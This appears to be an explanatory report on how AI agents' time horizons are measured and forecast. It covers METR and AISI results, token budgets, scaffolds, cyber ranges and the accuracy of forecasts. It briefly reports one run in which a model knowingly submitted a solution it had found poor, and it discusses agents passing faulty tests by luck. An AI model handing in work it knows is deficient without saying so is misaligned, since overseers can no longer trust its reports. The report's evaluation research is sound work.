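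METR replaced its task suite in November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Version 1.1 of the suite could not have supported that figure, since none of its tasks takes that long. But most human times in the new suite are estimates, so METR has extended the range it can measure partly by accepting more uncertainty about how long its tasks take. The new horizons are also hard to compare with earlier ones unless METR measures the same models on both suites.

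The update also includes open-ended tasks, on which models are further from the maximum score. In one, models designed AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the evaluations useful. But according to Faisal, the scores have improved, with Claude Opus 5.5 reaching "borderline above the bar" when every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The update has only a few open-ended tasks, and their results depend on the scorers' judgement.

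METR has also proposed a measure that doesn't require a pass mark. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first test on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, although METR considers that figure very uncertain. Six AI models had budgets of up to $10,000 per run, and their estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

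GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%, respectively. A pass mark of 2% would have given all four a score of zero. Measuring the size of the speedup can also distinguish stronger agents as long as further improvement is possible. However, the first test covers only one task, and its remaining gains may be unusually hard to find because contributors to the contest had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

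## How budget, tools and type of task change the rate

An agent's success rate can change even when the model and the tasks stay the same. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that one recent frontier model had an 80% time horizon on cyber tasks of about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about four hours with a limit of 50 million. Each figure applies only to that token limit, the scaffold used and cyber tasks.

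### How many tokens an agent may use

AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit on its narrow cyber suite to keep horizons comparable and measurable, but acknowledges that this understates what models can do. On its ranges, it allows up to 100 million tokens. The budget can determine whether an agent succeeds at all, since no model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

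Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the human times of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each one. The relationship was roughly

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with a between 0.7 and 1.0.

Doubling a task's length raises the tokens needed by 62 to 100%, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Raising the limit twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, increased the recent model's horizon only sixfold. If tokens were the only obstacle, the horizon would have grown 20- to 70-fold.

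In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run on a subset of its private tasks, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns on a subset of its own. Both let the agent replace older parts of its record with a summary, so it could keep working when the full record was too long for the model to read at once. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

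The success rates AISI measured rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds four points, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens adds about 17 points, and gaining another 17 requires a budget of a billion tokens.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) give the details behind AISI's July report in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks, with ten runs per task. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and the run counted as a success if any answer was correct. In half the runs, the agent learned whether each answer was correct, while in the other half it learned only that its answer had been saved.

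| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain over usual limit | Success, one long run | Success, any of ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 62.5% | 65.3% |
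| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 tasks. Tokens also matter on the two software benchmarks, where AISI's July report found an improvement of about 25% between 1 and 10 million tokens. The gains there were small because the usual limits are already high enough to capture most of that improvement.

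The study also includes earlier AISI results on 71 capture-the-flag challenges and a range called The Last Ones. All ten models tested on the challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens, as were three of the five tested on the range at 100 million. However, McFadyen and colleagues count a model as still improving if a tenfold increase in tokens would add just one percentage point at the current rate.

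Extra tokens help much less on some other tasks. When METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) raised the token limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million, the preliminary time horizon barely changed. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised success on the Cybench puzzles but did not meaningfully help on a set of defensive security tasks, where Claude Opus 4.8 earned most of its points for under $0.80 per task. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, reports that performance levels off beyond some number of tokens for models from every period it examined. AISI suggests that more tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code it has written.

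An equal token limit doesn't give agents equal resources. On the circuit-design tasks of *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged a score of 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open-weight model GLM-5.3 averaged 0.48 with 34.5 million. Prices differ even more. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a limit in dollars would favour different models from a limit in tokens.

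### Why a fixed limit can distort a trend

A larger budget raises time horizons without changing how fast they grow if it multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor. If newer models gain more from it, horizons grow faster at the larger budget. Let g be the factor by which the larger budget multiplies a model's horizon. Then

doublings per year at the large budget = doublings per year at the small budget + yearly rise in log₂ g.

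Suppose an older model has a horizon of 20 minutes at the small budget, and one released a year later has a horizon of 80 minutes. The horizon has doubled twice in a year, or once every six months. Now suppose the larger budget doubles the older model's horizon to 40 minutes but multiplies the newer model's by eight, to 640 minutes. At that budget, the horizon has doubled four times in the same year, or once every three months.

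AISI found such an effect among models released over the previous year. The trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* puts the doubling time at 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

For frontier models, the larger budget raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, a factor of seven. The middle of The Decoder's range for the small budget is a doubling time of 79 days. A trend 60% steeper than that adds about 2.8 doublings a year, which is also a factor of seven. The figures are therefore consistent only if the larger budget barely raised the horizons of the best models a year earlier.

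The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the suite as AISI described it in May. It comes from a logistic fit with a penalty, which can produce a finite horizon even when an agent solves nearly every task. In that case, the penalty affects the estimated horizon, as it did in METR's mistaken fits.

McFadyen and colleagues provide separate evidence that newer models make better use of large budgets. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its five runs solved it. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks they analyzed, and solved those tasks more consistently on five. Savings in tokens per solved task were less consistent. According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

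A trend measured at a low token limit is still useful because it tracks progress in what agents can do with few tokens. But someone worried about a well-funded attacker needs the trend at a high limit. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range, which would serve both purposes. Some comparisons stay the same at a higher limit. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full 96-task suite, each open-weight model still matched the same closed model as before.

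### One long run or several short ones

A tester with 50 million tokens can spend them on one long run or divide them among shorter ones. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The tester could instead make 25 runs of 2 million tokens each. If those runs were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 72%, compared with the possible 30% for the single long run.

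But if the 5% means that the agent always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest, 25 short runs still solve only 5% of the tasks. The long run then shows an ability that no number of short runs would. In practice, the benefit of restarting depends on the task. In McFadyen and colleagues' results, ten short runs with the same total budget helped a great deal on the medical and expert questions but little on mathematics and software, where each run needs many tokens to make progress. Newer models also gained less from restarting than older ones.

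*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared continuing one attempt with starting new, independent ones, for four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in budget, because the best of 11 equally good attempts is ten times as likely to be among any given ten as to be the eleventh. All four systems kept improving throughout the range when they continued a single attempt, but by the largest budgets, each was gaining fewer than 400 points per tenfold increase. Once the gain falls below 400, additional tokens help more when used for new attempts than for continuing an old one.

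Someone still has to recognise the best of several attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers raised success by 25 points when the agent learned whether each was correct, and by 9 points when it didn't. Such feedback is realistic for software, since a program can often check whether it works, but a doctor with ten different answers to a medical question has no such check.

### Changing the scaffold

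GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower when METR moved from Vivaria, its own software platform, to AISI's Inspect. Across all five models compared, 51 tasks had a higher average score on Vivaria and 31 had a higher average on Inspect. If neither platform had an advantage and the tasks were independent, a split at least that uneven would arise about 4% of the time. Only three tasks individually showed a significant difference, and METR saw no pattern in the outliers.

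A more common objection is that METR's scaffolds are too basic. METR mostly uses two, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the agent repeatedly takes an action and sees the result. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals before the agent carries out the best one. Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised their coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, for their own models, so one might expect those tools to do better.

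METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex, then compared the time horizons with those from its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, about what two equally good scaffolds would produce, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Codex and Claude Code are mainly for working with a person, and some of the failures reflected that. GPT-5 often ended a run in Codex by offering to do more, although there was no user to respond. In one run with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan to the end, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks minor changes to the prompts could improve the results moderately. Because the uncertainty in a time horizon is large, the test can't rule out a moderate advantage for either scaffold, but it doesn't support the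 idea that METR's figures are far too low because it lacked a better scaffold.

Other tools can affect success rates more. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 tasks that involve operating desktop and web applications. Letting Claude Opus 4.7 perform several actions per step raised its completion rate from 13.9% to 18.2%, or about five more tasks. Because the benchmark limits runs to 500 steps, the change also let the agent do more in each run, and its average number of tool calls per task rose from 318 to 597.

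### Whether human time predicts success elsewhere

All three of METR's task collections consist largely of software work. Gradient Updates' *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives this as probably the most important reason that many ten-minute jobs remain unautomated. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the approach to nine existing benchmarks to test how far it extends.

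Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both a horizon and a slope. For those, METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, where doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. It then found the horizon that would produce the observed score. This method can't test whether human time predicts success, because it assumes so. Testing that requires separate results for shorter and longer tasks.

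In mid-2025, METR estimated horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and found that they doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system, which METR measured by another method, doubled about every 20 months.

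The approach failed for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67% on clips of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. METR then ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks which parts of each video a person needs to see. Doubling the length of those parts lowered the success rate by an estimated 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero.

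Questions about long videos aren't necessarily longer or more complicated, and a person can skip through an hour of footage in a few minutes, so video length is a poor measure of human time. These results therefore show that METR's method can't use video length in place of human time, but they don't show whether actual human times would have predicted success.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) covers a much wider range of work. Experienced workers judged AI responses to thousands of representative labour-market tasks. Success fell only slowly as tasks got longer, so the time a human needs predicts success less well on these tasks than on METR's suite. The length of tasks models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months.

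That doubling time is short, but it doesn't mean that AI is improving faster at office work than at software. If the log-odds of success on every task rise by r per month, and β is the slope of the success curve, then

doubling time = (β × ln 2)/r.

If the odds of success double every four months, the time horizon doubles every four months with a slope of 1 and every two months with a slope of 0.5, even though the models improve equally fast in both cases. When the curve is flat, a small gain in reliability produces a large gain in task length, which makes a time horizon less informative than the success rate.

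In *OSWORLD 2.0*, by contrast, success fell steeply as tasks got longer. Its median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, but no model in the comparison exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer task. METR's curve for the older Claude Opus 4.6 predicts about 72% success on software tasks of about two and a half hours. Part of the gap may come from *OSWORLD 2.0*'s scoring, which requires a complete solution to pass an average of 27 separate checks.

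Agents often struggled with tasks that people found easy, so the time a task took people was a poor guide to whether agents could complete it. Agents mostly managed the clicking and coding, but failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, or guessed when they should have asked the user. Claude Opus 4.8 reaches 83.5% on the earlier and much shorter OSWorld tasks, so agents have largely caught up on the kind of computer work where they seemed far behind in 2025.

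### Messier tasks

Real work is often messier than METR's tasks, even within software. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites an experiment in the original 2025 paper. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 ways real work tends to be harder than their tasks, such as having to compete with others or deal with a changing situation. They then used the list to score the messiness of every task of a minute or longer. On the messier half, no model had a success rate above 30%.

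Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result, since messy tasks are closer to real jobs. But the 30% is an average over tasks of very different lengths, so it can't be compared directly with a 50% time horizon. Also, a program can score even the messier tasks.

The usual reply is that the trend in horizons matters more than their absolute length. Kwa and colleagues argue that their forecast of much longer tasks within a decade would hold even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten. If horizons double every seven months, an error of that size delays any given horizon by about 23 months. METR's study of other domains partly supports this reply, because it found exponential or faster growth in every domain, although the horizons themselves differed greatly in length.

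Witkin answers that the errors are unlikely to be the same at every length. Experts might finish the long tasks much faster than the people METR timed, but they could hardly finish the shortest tasks any faster. Suppose the listed times are right for one-minute tasks but four times too long for eight-hour tasks. An agent that moves from one-minute to eight-hour tasks then appears to have gained about nine doublings when it has gained seven, and the true doubling time is almost 30% longer than the measured one. This would slow the trend without ending it. Similar growth on other benchmarks can't settle the question, because METR also estimated many of the human times for those benchmarks, and their tasks are also easy to score.

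### What undefended cyber ranges leave out

AISI's two original ranges simulate small networks that nobody is defending, and the agent starts with access to them. In its April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI noted that the ranges also lack defensive software and that the agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

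The missing parts can change the success rate. An attacker first has to get in, and might fail before starting any of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. A defender might then notice the intrusion and stop it, and the risk of this grows with each step. If each step had a 5% chance of detection that ended the attempt, an agent would get through all 32 unnoticed only 19% of the time. A 60% completion rate on the undefended range would then fall to about 12%, even if the agent were just as good at every step. An agent might also work more cautiously once detection had consequences, or adapt after a setback, so nobody can calculate the defended rate from the undefended one.

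AISI promised active defences in May 2026, but its ranges still lacked them in July. No title in AISI's list of posts up to 26 October mentions results against active defenders. Zero Energy's stronger protections make a network harder to break into, but they don't by themselves test how an agent copes with someone who notices it and responds.

Some evidence comes from partly defended systems. *AgentCyberRange* includes automated defences on individual machines, and some frontier systems got past them. AISI's engineers also used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of AISI's research platform, which had the same detection systems as the live version. Every model found problems worth fixing, but finding a weakness is only one part of completing an attack. On defence, *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government article, similarly warns that tests in artificial environments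 give only a limited understanding of how useful a model will be in practice.

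## Forecasting future systems, and how past forecasts fared

Future systems can't be tested yet, so forecasters usually extend the trend in measured time horizons and then use the success curve to estimate a success rate. These forecasts carry over the errors in the measured horizons and also depend on an assumption about the pace of progress.

### From a trend to a success rate

The usual procedure has three steps:

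1. Plot the logarithm of the time horizon against release date for models that set a record when they came out, and fit a straight line. The line's steepness is the number of doublings per year, which also gives the doubling time.
2. Extend the line to the date of interest.
3. Use the projected horizon in the success curve to predict the success rate on a task of a given length.

Suppose today's 50% horizon is h₀, the doubling time is D months, and the task takes a person time t. With a slope of β, the predicted odds of success m months from now are

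p/(1 − p) = (h₀/t)^β × 2^(βm/D).

An agent with a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 has odds today of (4/20)^0.6, or 0.38, on a 20-hour task, which is a success rate of 28%. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches 32 hours in a year, and the predicted success rate on the same task is 57%. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches about 13 hours in a year, and the predicted rate is 44%.

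| | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate now | 28% | 28% |
| In one year | 57% | 44% |
| In two years | 82% | 61% |
| Time until 50% success | 9 months | 16 months |
| Time until 80% success | 23 months | 40 months |

The starting horizon is uncertain too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that the choice of tasks often makes it uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. With four-month doubling, the one-year prediction is 57% if the starting horizon is 4 hours, 47% if it is 2 hours and 67% if it is 8 hours. With seven-month doubling, the range is 34% to 54%, which overlaps the four-month range. A factor-of-two error in the starting horizon moves every projected date by one doubling time, while an error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead the forecast goes.

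For some models, the starting uncertainty is much larger. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, and Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR as saying of it, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." With a slope of 0.6, the two ends of that interval give success rates of 30% and 67% on a 20-hour task before any projection.

The forecast also depends on the slope. If it is 1 instead of 0.6, the agent with a 4-hour horizon starts at 17% on the 20-hour task and reaches 62% after a year of four-month doublings. The procedure assumes that future agents will have the same slope as current ones. METR found that one shared slope predicts results best, which offers some support for this assumption, but only for agents and task lengths that METR has already tested.

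### How the choice of data changes the doubling time

METR's January 2026 data give three doubling times, depending on the first year included. The last two columns apply each doubling time to the same 20-hour task.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Success in one year | Success in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 45% | 64% |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 55% | 79% |
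| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 68% | 92% |

After two years, the projected horizons differ by a factor of 22, from 53 hours to almost 1,200. The success rates differ much less because the success curve is shallow and cannot go above 100%. Comparing forecasts by horizon can therefore overstate how much forecasters disagree about a particular task.

A long window includes more models, so no single measurement affects the result much. A short window reflects a change of pace sooner, but it includes very few models. Even the whole version 1.1 trend uses only 11 record-setting models, and METR's 95% interval for its doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. The 89-day estimate uses a subset of those models, and METR gives no interval for it.

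Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, refitted the trend since 2023 with models released up to April 2026, leaving out any with a horizon above 16 hours. Their doubling time of 129 days (95% interval 102 to 154) nearly matches METR's 131. If that trend continues, around December 2026 agents will have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 40 hours (a work week), and around September 2027 one that takes 167 hours (a work month). Using the trend since 2019 instead moves those dates to November 2027 and November 2028. Malo, Yu and Qiu call these dates extrapolations, and their error bands don't include the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks.

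They also tested an earlier trend against later models by fitting a line to the record-setting models released before late February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent, and comparing it with the eight that followed. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, typically by a factor of 3.6. With a slope of 0.6 and an error of that size, a predicted success rate of 50% would correspond to an actual rate of 68%.

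Missing all eight is weaker evidence against the method than it sounds, because if growth speeds up once, every later model lands above the old line. The eight results therefore amount to little more than one miss. The test also uses horizons that METR measured later, so it shows how the method would have done, not how any published forecast did. Still, it shows the risk of relying on a long window after the pace has changed.

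AISI's estimates for cyber tasks changed just as quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that they had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. A horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

AISI had checked whether its February figure depended on any one model by leaving out each model in turn, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check measures only how much each existing model affects the trend line. It can't show whether later models will fall near the line, and the next two models didn't. AISI had warned that its curve "is not a future prediction". AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

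METR's software results partially check AISI's. Using METR's data, AISI calculated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The two suites gave similar rates despite using different tasks and different human times, which makes it less likely that either rate comes from a quirk of one suite. However, many of the models are the same, so the agreement is weak evidence about whether the next generation will follow the trend.

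Peters found that models' 50% horizon on public cyber tasks doubled about every five months. The best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of about six minutes, a tenth of METR's figure for software. The exponential curve accounted for 94% of the variation, but it was fitted to only seven models, none released between March 2022 and June 2024. Peters also gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 scores of zero on all the puzzle sets without running them. The Lyptus follow-up found a similar doubling time of about six months, according to The Decoder.

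Peters's projection contains an error. He wrote that a six-minute horizon would take a little over five years to reach a full week. If the horizon doubled every five months, it would reach a 40-hour working week in about three and a half years and 168 hours in about four and a half.

The six-minute starting point may have been a bigger problem. The trend implied a horizon of about 12 minutes five months later, but Peters noted in his November update that Anthropic had reported an 82% success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 on a subset of Cybench, whose tasks had first-solve times of up to 25 hours. Peters had run each model once per task and allowed at most 25 tool calls on Cybench, while Anthropic used its own setup. His doubling time could still be about right if those limits reduced every model's performance equally, but the results on token budgets suggest that tight limits affect newer models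 more.

### Growth curves that agree so far

The straight line on a logarithmic plot is also an assumption. In its original paper, METR compared exponential growth with growth by a fixed number of minutes per year and with hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted much better for models released between 2019 and March 2025. METR also decided against a logistic trend, which eventually levels off. Horizon growth had shown no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown in the data, tiny changes in the measurements can shift the level at which the curve flattens by a huge amount.

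Gentler departures from exponential growth are much harder to rule out. A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's version 1.1 results, with models up to GPT-5.2, gave each task its own difficulty and fitted four curves to the growth of ability over time. One was a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic and a power law both came out faster than exponential, and the fourth curve levelled off. All four fitted about equally well and had the same Brier score, 0.067.

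The Brier score is the standard measure of accuracy for forecasts stated as probabilities. For N forecasts, it is

(1/N) × Σ (f − o)²,

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A score of 0.067 is what a forecaster would get by always being 93% sure and being right 93% of the time. It is this low largely because many combinations of agent and task are easy to predict, such as a recent model on a one-minute task.

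The four curves scored equally well on past results but gave very different forecasts. With the curve that levels off, the 50% horizon almost never reached a month, while the other three eventually pass any threshold. Adding older models, going back to GPT-2, didn't distinguish the curves either.

A hypothetical example shows how long such curves can stay close to each other. An agent has a 4-hour horizon, which takes about four months to double. Each later doubling takes 10% longer than the one before in the first column, and 10% less time in the last column.

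| Months ahead | Horizon, slowing growth | Horizon, exponential growth | Horizon, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.1 hours | 11.3 hours | 11.7 hours |
| 12 | 27 hours | 32 hours | 42 hours |
| 24 | 122 hours | 256 hours | 1,660 hours |

The shape of the curve hardly affects a six-month forecast, because the three horizons then differ by only about 5%, far too little for METR's suite to detect. It heavily affects forecasts for several years ahead. After two years, the largest horizon is almost 14 times the smallest, and the predicted success rates on the 20-hour task are 75%, 82% and 93%. The accelerating curve reaches infinity after 40 months.

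Past horizons can't settle the question, so forecasters have to argue from causes. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It expects slower growth to return in 2026 or 2027, because by then reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, will take up a sizable share of spending on computing. Developers can quickly expand a kind of training while it is small, but once it takes up much of the budget, it can't grow much faster than the budget does. This reasoning is plausible but dates the slowdown only roughly, and the models released by April 2026 showed no clear sign that growth was slowing.

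### Predicting benchmark scores in two steps

Forecasters can also predict a model's score on a benchmark without knowing how long the benchmark's tasks take. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) first predicts a model's general capability, then uses that prediction to predict the score.

Their preferred measure of general capability is an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and choose the better one. The two steps are

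Elo = c × (release date) + d

score = σ(e × Elo + f).

The researchers fit the first equation only to models that were the best available at release, because the forecast is about the best model at a given time. They fit the second to all their models, assuming that strong and weak models with known ratings lie on the same curve.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives a logistic curve in the release date, the same shape a direct one-step forecast would use. Using two steps helps because each can use different data. A benchmark may have results for only a handful of leading models, but many more models have Elo ratings. METR's approach also has two steps, but it uses the logarithm of the time horizon instead of Elo. It can predict success on tasks of any given length, while an Elo forecast covers only the benchmark it was fitted to.

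Before using the method on agents, Pimpale and colleagues tested six versions of it on 38 models and six benchmarks, most of which were sets of questions rather than agent tasks. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted each version to the earlier groups and predicted the best scores in the next one. The table shows the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight, in percentage points.

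| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Common factor across benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The common factor is a single number, calculated from a model's scores on many benchmarks, that accounts for most of the differences between models. It did slightly better than Elo, but calculating it requires a full set of benchmark scores, which many leading models don't have, so the researchers chose release date and Elo. They acknowledge that some of their test periods lasted only two months, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year or more ahead would be.

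They then ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with a simple scaffold, limiting each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For RE-Bench, they used METR's results. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, they made one forecast for agents with the simple scaffold and another for the best publicly reported agents. The scaffold made a large difference on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with theirs and 62% with the best public one.

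For January 2026, they predicted that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, and that agents with the simple scaffold would score 54% and 55%. They predicted a RE-Bench score of 0.73, where 1 is the experts' level, and gave no separate figure for optimised agents. They warned that all these forecasts might be too low because most of their data came from models that didn't use extra computation to reason before answering.

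### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the best benchmark scores at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the 421 participants as mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. They predicted scores on the same three benchmarks as the two-step method, plus OSWorld and FrontierMath.

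| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Two-step forecast, January 2026 | Median survey forecast, end of 2025 | Actual best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | none | 40% | 40.7% |

During the survey, OpenAI announced results for o3 that raised the starting scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the survey's median forecasts were off by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change from the higher starting scores would have been off by 30.

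The two-step method had a root-mean-square error of 12 points on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, which is not much more than in its short backtests and respectable for a forecast almost a year ahead. It did far worse than the survey on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues had also expected RE-Bench scores to reach the experts' level around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Scores reached that level by the end of 2025, which is inside the interval, but the interval was wide enough to include almost any outcome.

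These comparisons aren't exact. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and Epoch thinks other models might have done better if someone had tested them. The Cybench result covers only some of the challenges. The best reported scores can't be used to check the predictions for the simple scaffold, because checking those predictions would require running the newer models with that scaffold.

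Both methods made almost the same mistakes on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. The Cybench history available in early 2025 was misleading. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, most models scored below 25% through late 2024, and the sharp rise came in the second half of 2025. On Irregular's hardest private tasks, success rates stayed near zero until mid-2025 and then rose to about 60% by late autumn. Forecasters can't extrapolate a trend from a series of zeros, and they face the same problem when agents fail every run of a long task.

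Survey participants had other reasons for forecasting low scores. Epoch read the few dozen explanations they left and found that many had expected AI companies not to publish high Cybench scores, because these would attract scrutiny. The companies published them anyway. Forecasting the best reported score partly involves predicting what companies will choose to test and report.

Both forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, 87% and 88%, were too high, perhaps because of the benchmark's faults. At the time, Epoch doubted that faulty problems had held scores down to 80%, since earlier analyses had estimated that 5 to 10% of problems had errors. But if agents had failed all 82 problems whose tests OpenAI's audit later found faulty, the highest possible score would have been about 84%. Agents could exceed that limit, because they can pass a faulty test by luck or by having seen the problem in training,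 and Epoch counted 87% of the problems as solved by at least one model. Still, the forecasts left little or no room for faulty tests.

Participants who expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. Staff of the AI Futures Project, which expects very fast progress, were among the better forecasters on Cybench. But the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that one of them did worst on SWE-bench Verified and two did worst on RE-Bench, all by predicting too much progress.

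### What experts and markets expected of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to predict the longest 80% time horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

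The experts' figure implies a doubling time of about seven months, which matches METR's trend since 2019. If they had extended the recent trend of roughly one doubling every four months, their figure would have been about 6.4 hours.

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. That was already longer than the public's forecast for the end of December and within half an hour of the other two forecasts. Measured in doublings, nearly nine-tenths of the growth that experts had expected by that date had happened in 18 days. Some panellists may have answered after the announcement, so forecasts made without that information could have been even lower.

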